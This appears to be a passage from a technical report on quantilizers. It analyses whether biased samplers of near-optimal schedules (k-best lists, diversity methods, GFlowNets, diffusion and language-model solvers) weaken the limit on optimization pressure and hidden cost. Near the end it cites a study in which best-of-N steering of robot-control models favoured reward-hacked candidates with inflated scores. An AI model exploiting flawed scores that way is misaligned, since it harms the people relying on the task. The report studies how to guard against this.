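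For the 20 jobs, the 1,000 best orders are all within four hours of the 1,540-hour optimum, although the margin allows 154 hours. Of these, 889 exceed the optimum by at most three hours, and the other 111 are an arbitrary selection from the 2,382 orders that exceed it by four. Every order on the list is at most four swaps of neighbouring jobs away from the shortest-first order. A uniform draw from the list applies 51 bits of pressure, compared with about 15 for a uniform draw from the whole near-optimal set.

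### Measuring diversity

The solutions in a k-best list are similar mainly because the list ranks them only by objective value. Any correct algorithm would return the same list, apart from ties, so a planner who wants variety has to ask for it separately. Hanaka, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Diverse Shortest Paths Efficiently*, instead attribute the similarity to methods like Lawler's, which build new solutions from the best one.

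Most methods measure the Hamming distance between solutions, which is the number of yes-or-no variables on which they differ. Two measures for a whole list are common:

- **Sum of distances:** add up the distances between all pairs of solutions.
- **Smallest distance:** take the distance between the two most similar solutions.

If the distance between two job orders is the number of job pairs they run in a different order, 1324 and 2143 are again the most diverse pair of near-optimal orders, at a distance of 3. In a set of three near-optimal orders, the smallest distance between any two is at most 2, and only the set of 2134, 1324 and 1243 reaches this maximum. The distances in that set sum to 6, but so do the distances between 1324, 2143 and any third near-optimal order.

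If repeats are allowed, the sum can be largest for a list with little variety. Listing 1324 twice and 2143 twice gives a sum of 12, while the best list of four different orders reaches only 11.

The choice of distance also matters. Petit and Trapp (2015) point out in *Finding Diverse Solutions of High Quality to Constraint Optimization Problems* that delaying every activity by one minute gives a very different schedule by Hamming distance, but users would consider it nearly the same. Swapping a few activities at the start of the day with a few at the end may matter much more to them.

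### Algorithms and hardness

Malaguti, Monaci and Paronuzzi (2026), in *Computing diverse solutions to optimization problems*, prove that maximizing the sum of distances between solutions can be NP-hard even when finding an optimum is trivial. In their example, each job has tool conflicts with exactly r others. A solution picks one job, and its value is that job's number of conflicts, so every solution is optimal. Two solutions differ on 2r − 2 conflicts if their jobs conflict with each other, and on 2r if they don't. The sum for p solutions reaches its upper bound only if no two of the p jobs conflict, and deciding whether p such jobs exist is NP-complete.

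Some problems with more structure are easy. Hanaka and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds k shortest routes, all of exactly the minimum length, with the largest sum of pairwise distances. A road on m of the k routes adds m(k − m) to the sum, because that many pairs of routes differ on it. The algorithm replaces each road with k copies that have weights k − 1, k − 3, down to 1 − k. For three routes the weights are 2, 0 and −2, so using a road once, twice or three times adds a total of 2, 2 or 0, which matches m(k − m). A standard network-flow algorithm then finds k routes that share no copies and have the largest total weight. Similar reductions work for assignments and for spanning trees, which connect every point of a network without forming a loop.

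But if the routes only have to stay within a length limit, finding even the two most different ones is NP-hard. The proof takes a network with n junctions, adds a separate route of length n, and sets the limit at n. Another route within the limit differs from the added route on 2n − 1 roads only if it visits every junction in the original network. Hanaka and colleagues leave open whether the problem is still hard when the limit is close to the length of the shortest route.

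*Obtaining Approximately Optimal and Diverse Solutions via Dispersion* (2022) gives polynomial-time approximation algorithms for finding diverse sets of near-shortest routes and near-maximum matchings. The algorithms guarantee that the sum of distances between the solutions in a set is at least half the maximum possible.

Finding diverse solutions can also be easier than counting all solutions. In a road network, a minimum cut is a smallest set of roads whose closure separates a depot from a shop. *An FPT Algorithm for Diverse Minimum s-t Cuts* (2026) notes that counting these cuts is #P-hard, but finding a collection of them that maximizes the sum of distances between cuts takes polynomial time. Maximizing the smallest distance instead is NP-hard even for three cuts. *Finding Diverse Solutions in Combinatorial Problems with a Distributive Lattice Structure* (2025) extends the polynomial-time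 algorithm for the sum to other problems, including stable matchings.

### Choosing from a pool, or searching for variety

Danna and Woodruff proposed a two-phase method in *How to select a small set of diverse solutions* (2009). The first phase runs the one-tree algorithm for up to an hour and collects at most 10,000 solutions within 1% of the optimum. The second selects ten that are as far apart as possible. They tested the method on 44 MIPLIB problems. According to Malaguti and colleagues, exact selection reached the ten-day limit in 28 cases, while the heuristics took at most a few minutes. The method worked well for binary variables but had scaling problems with general integer and continuous variables.

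The second phase can't restore variety that the first phase missed, so DiversiTree, by Ahanor and colleagues, looks for variety during the search. It first explores the branches with the best bounds. After finding a fixed number of solutions, it ranks branches by a weighted average of their bound, depth, and difference from the solutions already found. The recommended setting puts 94% of the weight on difference, 6% on depth and none on the bound, so only the limit on solutions' scores maintains quality.

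Ahanor and colleagues tuned the weights on 27 problems and tested the recommended setting on nine others. The resulting lists of ten solutions were 12% to 190% more diverse than the one-tree algorithm's but took longer to find. The settings that did best in tuning weren't the best on the test problems, though all of them beat the one-tree algorithm.

One example was a railway timetable with 77 yes-or-no variables and 6,264 solutions within 3% of the optimum. Pairs of solutions in DiversiTree's list of ten differed on an average of 30% of the variables, compared with 4% for the one-tree algorithm, whose list contained six different solutions. But a uniform draw from DiversiTree's list has a maximum density ratio M of about 626, which adds 9.3 bits of pressure.

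Malaguti and colleagues instead compute the whole list at once. Their main method matched or beat every other method on 37 of the problems that Danna and Woodruff also tried, while Danna and Woodruff's did so on 11. Part of the advantage may come from allowing repeated solutions in a list, since the new method returned fewer than ten different solutions on 28 of all 64 problems tested. On the six problems where lists of ten different solutions could be compared directly, the new lists were more diverse on four and equally diverse on two.

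### Routes and assignments

Hanaka and colleagues tested their algorithm on road networks of New York and Florida, using 400 pairs of places in each. They kept only pairs with at least 30 tied shortest routes, so all ten routes in a list were equally short. Their lists were 2.2 times as diverse as Eppstein's in New York and 2.6 times in Florida, and took almost no longer to compute. The whole difference in diversity comes from how each method chose among tied routes. We don't know how either list compares with ten random shortest routes.

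In *Sample-Cluster-Select*, Hashimoto and Uno (2025) generate 1,000 routes by random local search, group similar ones, and choose one from each group. On grids with 900 junctions, the average distance between routes was 59% lower in Yen's lists than in equally long lists from plain random local search. Choosing one route per group raised the local search average by about 20%. For delivery tours of 900 cities, the gain was under 3%, and some evolutionary algorithms did better. The chosen routes are local optima, which no small change improves, but the method sets no fixed limit on their scores, so some may be much worse than the optimum.

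Malaguti and colleagues also applied their method to random assignment problems with up to 800 workers and 800 tasks, using Murty's ranking for some of the subproblems. With 48 processor threads, the lists were on average within about 2% of the largest possible diversity at every problem size. *Navigating in Uncertain Environments with Heterogeneous Visibility* (2026) uses a simpler method for robot navigation, which finds the shortest path, puts an obstacle on it, and repeats.

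### Does diversity protect against hidden cost?

Suppose 90 of 100 short routes cross a bridge and the other 10 use a lane beside a river. A diverse list might contain five of each. If the bridge is closed, a uniform draw from this list fails 50% of the time, compared with 90% for a uniform draw from all 100 routes. But if the lane is flooded, the diverse list raises the failure rate from 10% to 50%.

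The argument for diversity depends on the harm lying in a feature that most good solutions share, and on the distance measure capturing that feature. This is plausible when a flaw in the model makes many solutions look good for the same wrong reason. The objection to diversity rests on unusual solutions being more dangerous, perhaps because nobody has tried them. A planner who trusts the base distribution because its common choices have a good record should expect this. Maximizing distance is then a second form of optimization, and it favours the solutions the planner knows least about. Hashimoto and Uno give the example of a route that makes a large loop and comes back almost to where it began, which is very different from the shortest route but which few cyclists would want.

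If the planner knows nothing about the hidden cost, only the probabilities matter. Giving 1324 and 2143 a probability of 1/2 each gives M = 2.5 and a factor of 12 in the cost guarantee. A two-best list has the same factor but averages 20.5 hours instead of 21.5. The diverse pair happens to avoid the dust, which affects only 1234, but it would do harm half the time if the problem were in 2143 instead.

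Choosing more diverse orders also uses more of the margin. Each reversed pair of jobs adds at least an hour to the total, so the distance between two orders can't exceed the sum of their extra hours over the optimum. The orders 1324 and 2143 have one and two extra hours, so their distance of 3 is the largest possible.

### When a person chooses from the list

Most of this research assumes that a person will make the final choice. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), a paper on power grids, argues that decision-makers may value things that are hard to express mathematically, such as political favour. Ahanor and colleagues add that a person who spots a missing constraint may find another solution on the list that satisfies it, without running the solver again.

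Diversity has a clearer benefit when a person chooses from the list than when a solution is drawn at random, because one harmless solution is enough if the person can recognize it. In the bridge example, there is about a one-in-three chance that ten random routes all cross the bridge, but the diverse list always includes a route that avoids it.

The benefit depends on what the person can see. Given two independent uniform draws from the five near-optimal orders, someone who knows about the dust picks 1234 only if both draws are 1234, which happens 4% of the time. Someone who doesn't know, and always takes the lower total, picks it 36% of the time, compared with 20% for a single random draw. Showing the scores could therefore make the outcome worse. These studies of diverse lists measured distances and running times, and none tested whether people choose better from the lists.

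With a fixed list, the person might pick the same entry every time, so the cost guarantee is no better than for a solver that returns a single solution. If the list is n independent draws from a quantilizer, the best-of-n bound applies, and the factor in the guarantee is at most n times the original. If a program picks ten diverse solutions from 1,000 such draws and a person chooses among them, n is 1,000, not ten. If the person chooses one of the ten at random instead, the multiplier falls to at most 100.

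## Learned samplers

An exact sampler for job orders puts the 1-hour job first with probability 3/5 because it has counted the near-optimal orders that start that way. When counting takes too long, a neural network can learn to estimate such probabilities. Training is slow, but a trained network draws solutions quickly and can handle many instances of the same problem. But its estimates come without a guarantee, so the planner rarely knows the maximum density ratio M.

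### One decision at a time

An autoregressive sampler builds a solution part by part, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. To order jobs, for example, the network takes the sequence so far as input and outputs a probability for each job that could come next. The probability of the whole order is the product of the probabilities of the jobs chosen at each step.

To draw uniformly, the network must learn how many near-optimal orders each choice leaves open, as well as which choices are allowed. Suppose it instead chooses with equal probability among the jobs that can still lead to one of the five near-optimal orders. It starts with job 1 half the time and job 2 half the time, although three of the orders start with job 1 and two with job 2. Since 1234 and 1243 also share their second job, they have probability 1/8 each. The other three have 1/4 each, and M is 1.25.

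### Trajectory balance

Emmanuel Bengio and co-authors introduced generative flow networks (GFlowNets) in 2021. The user gives every finished solution x a positive reward R(x), and the network learns to draw each solution with probability proportional to R(x).

Suppose the network builds the near-optimal orders by starting at 1234 and swapping neighbouring jobs. It can stop at once, or swap jobs 1 and 2, jobs 2 and 3, or jobs 3 and 4. After swapping jobs 1 and 2 or jobs 3 and 4, it can stop or swap the other of those two pairs as well. Each order has a reward of 1.

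The network's probabilities are the shares of water in a system where five litres enter at 1234 and one litre drains out at each order. Two paths lead to 2143, one through 2134 and one through 1243, and half a litre can arrive by each. So 1.5 litres flow from 1234 to each of 2134 and 1243, where one litre drains and half a litre continues. From 1234, the network therefore stops with probability 1/5, moves to 1324 with probability 1/5, and moves to 2134 or 1243 with probability 3/10 each. At 2134 and 1243, it stops with probability 2/3.

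Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, turned this picture into a condition on every path from the start to a finished solution x:

Z × (product of the forward probabilities) = R(x) × (product of the backward probabilities).

Z is the total flow, and a backward probability is the share of the flow at a point that came from a given previous point. Both sides of the equation equal the flow along the path. For the path through 2134 to 2143, the left side is 5 × 3/10 × 1/3 = 1/2 and the right side is 1 × 1/2 = 1/2.

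Any network that meets the condition samples correctly, drawing each x with probability R(x)/Z. Summing the condition over all paths to x gives Z times the probability of drawing x on the left and R(x) on the right, because the backward probabilities of those paths sum to 1.

The trajectory balance loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. In each training step, the network draws a path, usually with some extra randomness for exploration, then adjusts its probabilities and its estimate of Z to reduce the loss. Older training methods check the balance at one point or one step at a time. "Trajectory balance: Improved credit assignment in GFlowNets" reports that checking whole paths sped up training and worked better for long sequences of choices.

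### Choosing the reward

A reward of 1 for near-optimal solutions and 0 for all others gives a uniform draw from the near-optimal set. If the base distribution isn't uniform, the planner can replace the 1 with the solution's base probability. The loss includes the logarithm of the reward, so the planner must replace the zeros with very small positive numbers. With 20 jobs, about one order in 24,000 is near-optimal. If the other orders had a reward of 0.01, 99.6% of the draws would not be near-optimal. A reward of one in a million would cut that to about 2%, and the planner can discard those draws.

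Such a reward is hard to learn from because an untrained network almost never finds a near-optimal order. A reward of exp(−β × objective) also differs between bad orders, so the network can learn from it from the start. The trained network then approximates the Gibbs distribution, and the planner can apply the same rejection step as for a Markov chain to make the draws uniform over orders whose objective is at most a threshold.

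### Several ways to build one solution

In the swap example, 2143 has two paths and every other order has one. If training made every path equally likely, 2143 would have probability 1/3 and the others 1/6, so M would be 5/3. The effect can be much larger when the network can select items in any order. There are ten times as many ways to build a selection of ten jobs as a selection of nine, so the larger selection would be ten times as likely.

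Trajectory balance avoids this bias because the backward probabilities divide a solution's reward among the paths that lead to it. Reinforcement learning normally trains a network to maximize reward. Whitammer and colleagues point out that adding a bonus for randomness can make the network sample in proportion to reward instead, but only if each state can be reached by only one path.

Backward probabilities don't help if the model treats several encodings of a schedule as different solutions, as can happen with identical machines. Even a perfectly trained GFlowNet then oversamples schedules with many encodings, unless the planner divides each schedule's reward by its number of encodings.

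### Scheduling with a flawed objective

In *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*, Zhang, Rainone and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to this report's question. They scheduled the operations of computer programs on four identical devices, where some operations need the results of others. The objective was the running time predicted by a simple model, which assumes that every operation's duration is known exactly and that data moves between devices instantly. They then tested the schedules on three less idealized models, with wrong durations, limited bandwidth or slow communication.

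The reward depended on the speedup, which is the running time on one device divided by the predicted time on four. With the speedup itself as the reward, finding good schedules took far too many draws. The logarithm of the reward was therefore set to (speedup − 4)/σ, where σ acts as a temperature. At σ = 0.005, the value used in the experiments, an increase of 0.01 in speedup makes a schedule about 7.4 times as likely. The network takes σ as an input, so a planner can change the optimization pressure without retraining it.

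Training one network for many programs raises another difficulty, because Z differs between programs. Zhang and colleagues avoided estimating Z. In a correct network, the reward times the backward probabilities, divided by the forward probabilities, equals Z on every path for a given program. They therefore trained the network to minimize the variance of this quantity's logarithm across a program's paths.

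They drew 1,000 schedules, kept the 100 with the best predicted times, and chose the one that did best on the more realistic model. They compared this with a standard heuristic, a genetic algorithm and PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. These are the speedups for one program, where 4 is the maximum:

| Method | Simple model | Wrong durations | Limited bandwidth | Slow communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
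| Heuristic (one schedule) | 3.23 | 2.75 | 1.02 | 1.74 |
| Genetic algorithm | 3.22 | 2.86 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| PPO | 3.28 | 3.07 | 1.38 | 1.87 |
| GFlowNet | 3.21 | 3.05 | 1.78 | 2.11 |

The GFlowNet had the lowest speedup on the objective and the highest on two of the three realistic models. On commercial programs not seen in training, it had the highest speedup on all three models. PPO also provided 100 candidates out of 1,000, so the number of candidates doesn't explain PPO's lower results.

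This supports the idea that less concentrated sampling protects against a flawed objective, but the final choice used the realistic model, which a planner with a hidden cost doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how a single random draw performed. For a harm that neither model measures, taking the best of 1,000 draws can multiply the factor in the cost guarantee by 1,000. Zhang and colleagues also measured how varied the schedules were, not whether their probabilities matched the rewards. The network assigns operations to numbered devices, so without a correction, a schedule that uses all four devices gets six times the weight of an equally fast one that uses a single device.

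### How a small imbalance affects M

A trained network never satisfies the balance condition exactly. The first theoretical result in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) concerns a network that should sample uniformly but sends too much flow through one early choice. Suppose ten yes-or-no choices lead to 1,024 solutions, and an extra 10% of the total flow enters one branch of the first choice. The total variation distance from uniform is then between 0.045 and 0.091, depending on which solutions the extra flow reaches.

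M is 1.09 if the extra flow spreads evenly over the 512 solutions on that side, and 94 if it all reaches one solution. The total variation distance only doubles between the two cases.

The planner could limit M by limiting the error on every path. Suppose the logarithms of the two sides of the balance condition never differ by more than c. The network's estimate of Z can then be too low by a factor of at most e^c, and the imbalance on the paths to a solution can add another factor of e^c, so M is at most e^(2c). For c = 0.05, that is about 1.11. But with 20 jobs there are too many paths to check, and the average loss over a sample of paths can be small even if one path has a very large error.

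*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Lei and co-authors that uses the same condition to bound the total variation distance. Lei and co-authors also offer a statistical test that checks random paths instead of all paths. But the test needs samples from the target distribution to cover the whole solution space, and the planner doesn't have them.

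### Learning from its own finds

A GFlowNet usually trains on paths that it draws itself, so training may never correct the probabilities it gives to solutions it doesn't find. Suppose the network in the swap example never swaps jobs 2 and 3. It can set Z to 4, give the other four orders a probability of 1/4 each, and have zero loss on every path it draws. M is then only 1.25. But if the network finds one in every 1,000 near-optimal schedules and samples those uniformly, M is 1,000 with the loss still at zero.

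Hu and colleagues use the trajectory balance loss to bound how far the network's distribution is from the target. They prove that the sum of the two KL divergences between these distributions, one in each direction, is at most 2r√C. Here r is the typical (root mean square) difference between the logarithms on the training paths, and C is the largest ratio, over all paths, of a path's share of the remaining error to its share of the training data. With r = 0.01, the bound is 0.02 if C = 1 and 2 if C = 10,000. If training never visits a path whose probability is wrong, C is infinite and the bound is useless.

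Hu and colleagues also prove that, if coverage stays good and several technical conditions hold, the bound on the KL divergences shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T training steps, down to a floor that depends on what the network can represent. Halving the part above the floor therefore takes four times as many steps. They acknowledge that coverage and the other conditions still need checking in practice, particularly for neural networks. Even a small KL divergence wouldn't limit M, as in the example of the sampler that favours one ruinous schedule.

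More exploration doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives an example in which a GFlowNet that sometimes makes random choices keeps returning to a region it has already learned and misrepresents other regions that should be likely. Training on paths from another source is also risky. *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (Atanackovic and Bengio, 2024) reports that GFlowNets were sensitive to such data, although the reward they had implicitly learned was robust to changes in the data.

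### Choices the network can't tell apart

Some errors remain however long the training lasts. Many GFlowNets for graph problems use graph neural networks, which describe each node of a graph by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. Two nodes can get the same description even though linking one or the other to a third node would produce different graphs.

Da Silva and colleagues tested this on networks of eight points, each with three links. Adding a link in one of two places gave two different networks, with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. An ordinary graph-network GFlowNet drew each half the time throughout training. The lower-reward network was therefore five times as likely as intended, so M was 5. A version that also used the network each choice would produce learned the correct probabilities.

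Another remedy is to add random numbers to the descriptions of the points. *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) proves that, with high probability, this lets a graph-network GFlowNet approximate any target distribution over networks built link by link. The proof shows that suitable settings exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them.

### Scores that reward over-optimization

Researchers often judge GFlowNets by how many high-reward solutions they find. Another popular score divides the average reward of the network's draws by the average reward under the target distribution and caps the ratio at 100%. This score is misleading for a quantilizer because a sampler that optimizes too hard gets the maximum score. With a Gibbs target, for example, a solver that always returned 1234 would score 100%.

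Da Silva and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They trained two GFlowNet variants without requiring the flow into each finished solution to equal its reward, and proved that such variants can sample from the wrong distribution. Both variants scored 100% on every task they were tested on. A standard GFlowNet sampled much more accurately but scored between 81% and 97%.

They propose comparing probabilities within small random groups of solutions instead. For each group, the test rescales the network's probabilities and the rewards so that each set sums to 1, then computes the total variation distance between them. On two tasks, the average over many groups had correlations of 0.99 and 0.90 with the true total variation distance and took up to 1,000 times less computation.

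This average can still be small when the sampler heavily favours a single solution. The earlier sampler favours one ruinous schedule among a million. A random group of 100 schedules has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including that schedule, so the average distance would be about 0.0001 even though M is about 10,001.

### Diffusion models and language models

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a solution remains. In *Effective Generation of Feasible Solutions for Integer Programming via Guided Diffusion*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2024) trained one on integer programs, each paired with one feasible solution. At each step, they steered the model towards satisfying the constraints and improving the objective, because it often broke constraints without this guidance. On each of four problem sets, more than 89.7% of its solutions were feasible. When the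 solver SCIP completed partial solutions from the model, more than 99.7% were feasible.

A model's ability to produce feasible solutions is little evidence that it samples them fairly. If the training data has only one solution per problem, the model can't learn from it how to divide probability among the rest, so it may learn the biases of whatever program supplied the examples. The guidance then changes the distribution further.

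Language models can also write out solutions as text. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that always returns feasible solutions on seven NP-hard problems, including routing and scheduling. It blocks badly formatted output, repairs solutions that break constraints, and returns the best of several draws. Training compares the best solution in each batch with the worse ones and makes the best more likely. The system is therefore a randomized optimizer and does not sample from a chosen distribution.

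The repair step would bias the output of even a random model. For delivery tours, it removes repeated stops and inserts the missing ones where they seem best. Suppose a model writes four job numbers at random, and a similar repair inserts each missing job where it adds least to the total completion time. This produces the order 1234 in 71 of 256 cases, or 28%, compared with 4% for a random order. Discarding invalid lists instead would keep the draw uniform over all 24 orders.

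Learning also doesn't remove the difficulty of sampling. *Optimizing Solution-Samplers for Combinatorial Problems* (Caramanis, Fotakis and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for problems such as the travelling salesman problem, there are compact families of distributions in which gradient-based training quickly reaches near-optimal solutions. But drawing a solution from the trained distribution may be intractable, and the theorem doesn't cover neural networks. Networks whose output changes only slightly when the problem changes slightly also face the same barriers as other stable samplers, such as disorder chaos in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model at low temperature.

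### Correcting a model with known probabilities

An autoregressive model gives the exact probability s(x) of each solution it draws, so the planner can correct the model's bias by rejecting some draws. The model that chose equally among the allowed jobs gave two orders a probability of 1/8 each and three orders a probability of 1/4 each. If the planner always keeps the first two and keeps each of the other three with probability 1/2, the accepted draws are uniform over the five orders, and the planner accepts 5/8 of draws on average.

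When a GFlowNet can reach a solution x by several paths, s(x) is the sum of those paths' probabilities. Da Silva and colleagues estimate it by drawing paths backwards from x and averaging the ratio of forward to backward probability. For a diffusion model, s(x) usually can't be computed exactly because many sequences of noise can lead to the same solution.

Importance weights use the same probabilities to correct averages instead of individual draws. Each draw gets a weight equal to its target probability divided by s(x), up to a constant. If near-optimal solutions get a weight of 1/s(x) and others get 0, the average weight estimates the size of the near-optimal set, and therefore q. In the example, the weights are 8 and 4, and their average over the draws is 5.

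A planner can also use the model to propose moves in a Markov chain and apply the Metropolis–Hastings rule, as Nakano and Fujii did with a network that imitated a quantum sampler. If each proposal is a fresh draw from the model, the number of steps needed depends on the solution that the model most underweights. In the example, each solution's target probability is at most 1.6 times its probability under the model, so ten steps bring the total variation distance from the target below 0.0001. If the model gave some solution only a millionth of its target probability, the same guarantee would require millions of steps.

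No correction can restore a solution that the model never proposes. The network that missed 1324 draws the other four orders with probability 1/4 each, so rejection changes nothing, every importance weight is 4, and the Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts every proposal. The estimated size of the near-optimal set is 4 instead of 5, and more draws from the same model won't fix the error. Adding random swaps to the chain can help if the missing solutions are close to ones the model finds. Otherwise the planner needs a count that doesn't depend on the model, for example from a hash-based counter. If the counter finds about a million near-optimal schedules and the estimate from the model's weights is 1,000, then M is at least about 1,000.

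## Whether sampler bias undoes the limit on optimization pressure

Many of the samplers that can handle large scheduling problems have no proved limit on their maximum density ratio M. This suggests an argument that they can't protect a planner in the way a quantilizer does:

1. A quantilizer limits expected hidden cost, whatever that cost is, by keeping every solution's probability within a fixed multiple of its base probability. A biased sampler over the near-optimal set therefore needs a bounded M.
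2. Samplers that scale to large problems come without a proved bound on M.
3. The quantilizer's guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to them.

The premises imply only that a guarantee is missing. A biased sampler may still do little harm, and both premises have exceptions.

### If bias has nothing to do with harm

A planner may not need protection against every conceivable hidden cost. Suppose a sampler returns only near-optimal solutions, and let r(x) be its probability for solution x divided by the quantilizer's. The largest value of r is M. Then

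expected hidden cost of the sampler = expected hidden cost of the quantilizer + covariance of r and hidden cost.

The covariance over the quantilizer's draws is positive if the solutions the sampler favours tend to be more harmful than the others. If it is zero, the bias adds nothing to the expected hidden cost, however large M is.

For example, suppose one of the five near-optimal orders is harmful, and each is equally likely to be the harmful one. A solver that always returns 1234 then does harm with probability 1/5, the same as a uniform draw. Over 30 days, the solver either does harm every day, with probability 1/5, or never does. A new uniform draw each day would do harm at least once with probability 99.9%. If a single occurrence would be fatal, the planner should prefer the biased solver.

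But this assumption is hard to defend for anyone who wants a quantilizer. If hidden cost were also unrelated to the objective, an ordinary optimizer would do no more harm on average than the base distribution. A planner who wants a quantilizer must therefore believe that harm is related to the score across the whole feasible set but unrelated to the sampler's preferences within the near-optimal set. These beliefs are hard to hold together when the sampler prefers the best scores within that set, as many do, including solver pools, Gibbs samplers without a rejection step, and solvers with a little noise on the objective.

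A milder assumption limits how extreme the hidden cost can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimizing a flawed measure depends critically on the tail of its error distribution. If very large errors are common enough, optimizing the measure can work against the real goal.

The harm a biased sampler can do also depends on the tail of the hidden-cost distribution. Suppose a million near-optimal schedules have an average hidden cost of two hours. If the share of schedules above a given cost falls exponentially with that cost, the worst schedule has a hidden cost of about 28 hours, so no sampler can do more than about 14 times the average harm. If the share above t hours is instead 1/t², with a minimum cost of one hour, the average is still two hours, but the worst schedule is likely to have a hidden cost of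 around 1,000 hours. The planner couldn't tell which case applies from a few months of mild incidents.

### Why bias and harm might go together

Solvers often improve a score by using up slack, the room left before a schedule breaks a constraint. A tight route leaves no time for a detour, and a fully booked machine leaves no time for repairs. If the objective ignores delays, a solver may favour the schedules that delays damage most. The covariance would then be positive, and the bias would make things worse.

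This link is a conjecture. No study seems to have measured whether the near-optimal schedules that solvers favour cause more unmodelled harm than the rest. The bias could also be towards less harmful solutions, since the fast algorithm for the symmetric binary perceptron probably favours solutions with extra slack.

The evidence is better for a related effect, which *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart. Even if estimates are right on average, the most favourable one is likely to be too optimistic. Suppose 1,000 plans would each take 100 hours, but the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of two hours. The best-looking plan will have a prediction of about 93.5 hours, so it will take about 6.5 hours longer than predicted. A random plan from the best-looking 5% will have a prediction of about 95.9 hours on average, and so take about 4.1 hours longer than predicted.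 If a sampler favours the best predictions within that 5%, the average overrun will be more than 4.1 hours.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports this pattern in models that control robots. As the number of candidate actions grew, choosing the top-scoring one increasingly favoured candidates with inflated scores. Selection was still useful overall. The unsteered model completed tasks safely 43.8% of the time. With 75 candidates, some settings of a softer rule, which spreads probability over several high-scoring candidates, raised that rate by 8 to 9 percentage points. Making the rule very soft lost most of that gain.

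Those scores came from a predictor, whereas a scheduling program computes its objective exactly. The result is therefore most relevant to schedules that rely on estimated travel times or job lengths. It also concerns errors in the score, so we can't infer from it whether a sampler would favour harmful schedules among those with equal scores.

### Exact draws, and a cap that works without a proof

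The premise that scalable samplers lack a proved bound holds mainly for large problems that have no helpful structure and are too hard for hash-based sampling. Dynamic programming samples schedules of 20 jobs exactly, and approximate counting with rejection samples near-shortest paths exactly in an acyclic network of any size. UniGen at its usual tolerance has a proved M of at most 11.3 on problems where the SAT solver can finish.

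Even for those problems, a planner can impose a limit on some samplers. Suppose the sampler reports the exact probability s(x) of each solution it draws, as an autoregressive network does, and the planner knows the base probability p(x). The planner then

- chooses a factor F,
- keeps a draw x if s(x) is at most F × p(x),
- otherwise keeps it with probability F × p(x)/s(x), and draws again if it is rejected.

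Each attempt returns x with probability at most F × p(x), where p(x) is the base probability of x. If A is the share of attempts that succeed, the final probability of x is at most (F/A) × p(x). The planner can estimate A by counting successes and doesn't need a theorem about the network.

The network that chooses equally among the allowed jobs gives three of the near-optimal orders a probability of 1/4 each, six times their base probability, and the other two 1/8 each. With F = 4.8, the planner keeps a favoured order 80% of the time when it draws one, and A is 0.85. The factor in the cost guarantee falls from 6 to 5.65. With F = 3, the factor falls to 4.8, the same as for the exact quantilizer, but only 62.5% of attempts succeed.

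This cap also lets the planner detect a network that has found only one in 1,000 near-optimal schedules. If the network draws uniformly from those and the planner sets F = 1/q, only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and the guaranteed factor is 1,000/q. The network still misses the other schedules, but the planner can tell from the low success rate that the guarantee is weak. The method doesn't help with solver pools, quantum annealers or randomly perturbed objectives, because the planner usually can't compute their output probabilities.

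### How much testing can rule out

If the sampler's probabilities are unknown, the planner might rely on testing. To be 95% confident that a harmful solution has probability below δ, the planner needs about 3/δ draws in which it never appears. For δ = 0.001, that is about 3,000 draws, which would take more than eight years at one schedule a day.

A computer can generate the draws much faster, but the objective doesn't include the hidden harm, so someone would have to inspect each schedule or carry it out to find that harm. Statistical tests such as Barbarik don't solve this, because they check only the sampler's probabilities.

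A strong preference for one schedule is easier to find. If a sampler returns one schedule 1% of the time, that schedule will appear about three times in 300 draws, whereas a uniform sampler over a million schedules would rarely repeat any. The planner can then examine the repeated schedule closely. This check can miss smaller biases towards a single schedule, or biases spread over many harmful schedules.

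Testing works reasonably well for everyday losses but poorly for disasters, because the risk that remains after testing grows with the size of the harm, H. After n harmless draws, an expected harm of up to about 3H/n per draw is still plausible. With 3,000 draws, that is 3.6 seconds if H is one hour, but ten hours if H is 10,000 hours.

### The problem with a very small q

Suppose the planner finds a perfect sampler. The guarantee may still be too weak to be useful, because the permitted harm grows with 1/q.

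An early discussion of Taylor's proposal came close to raising this problem. One participant objected that there seemed to be no tractable algorithm for sampling from a quantilizer's distribution in general. The reply was that if q isn't too low, one can draw many candidates from the base distribution and evaluate them. The objector had in mind cases where about 1/q draws would take too long, so the system would have to search for a good action instead.

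Both points are right, and together they leave little room for advanced samplers. When q is one in a billion, rejection sampling takes about 17 minutes per accepted draw on a computer that scores a million random schedules per second, and it is exact, so it adds no bias. If only one feasible schedule in 2^40 is near-optimal, the same computer needs almost 13 days per draw. A better sampler could save that time, but even with a perfect one, the expected hidden cost could be as high as 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, times that of the base distribution. To guarantee an expected hidden cost of at most one hour, the planner would have to know that the base distribution averages less than about three billionths of a second, a requirement so strict that another factor of 11.3 from the sampler would hardly matter.

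Sampler bias matters more when q is moderate but base draws are slow to score or hard to produce. If scoring each schedule takes a one-minute simulation, one draw from the top 1/1,000 takes 17 hours. In other problems, the constraints are so tight that shuffling almost never produces a feasible schedule, so the planner needs a sampler even for the base distribution. If UniGen supplies the base draws and the planner keeps the best 1%, the factor in the quantilizer's guarantee is at most 1,130 instead of 100.

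A known ceiling on harm can make the quantilizer unnecessary. In the four-job example, suppose the base distribution's average hidden cost is 0.3 hours and no order has a hidden cost above two hours. Total completion time plus hidden cost then averages at most 22.44 hours for the quantilizer with q = 5/24, and is at most 22 hours for a solver that always returns 1234. Carey proves a related result, that when hidden harms have a ceiling but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either pure optimization or the base distribution, and never from a quantilizer in between.

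#### Harms with a simpler structure

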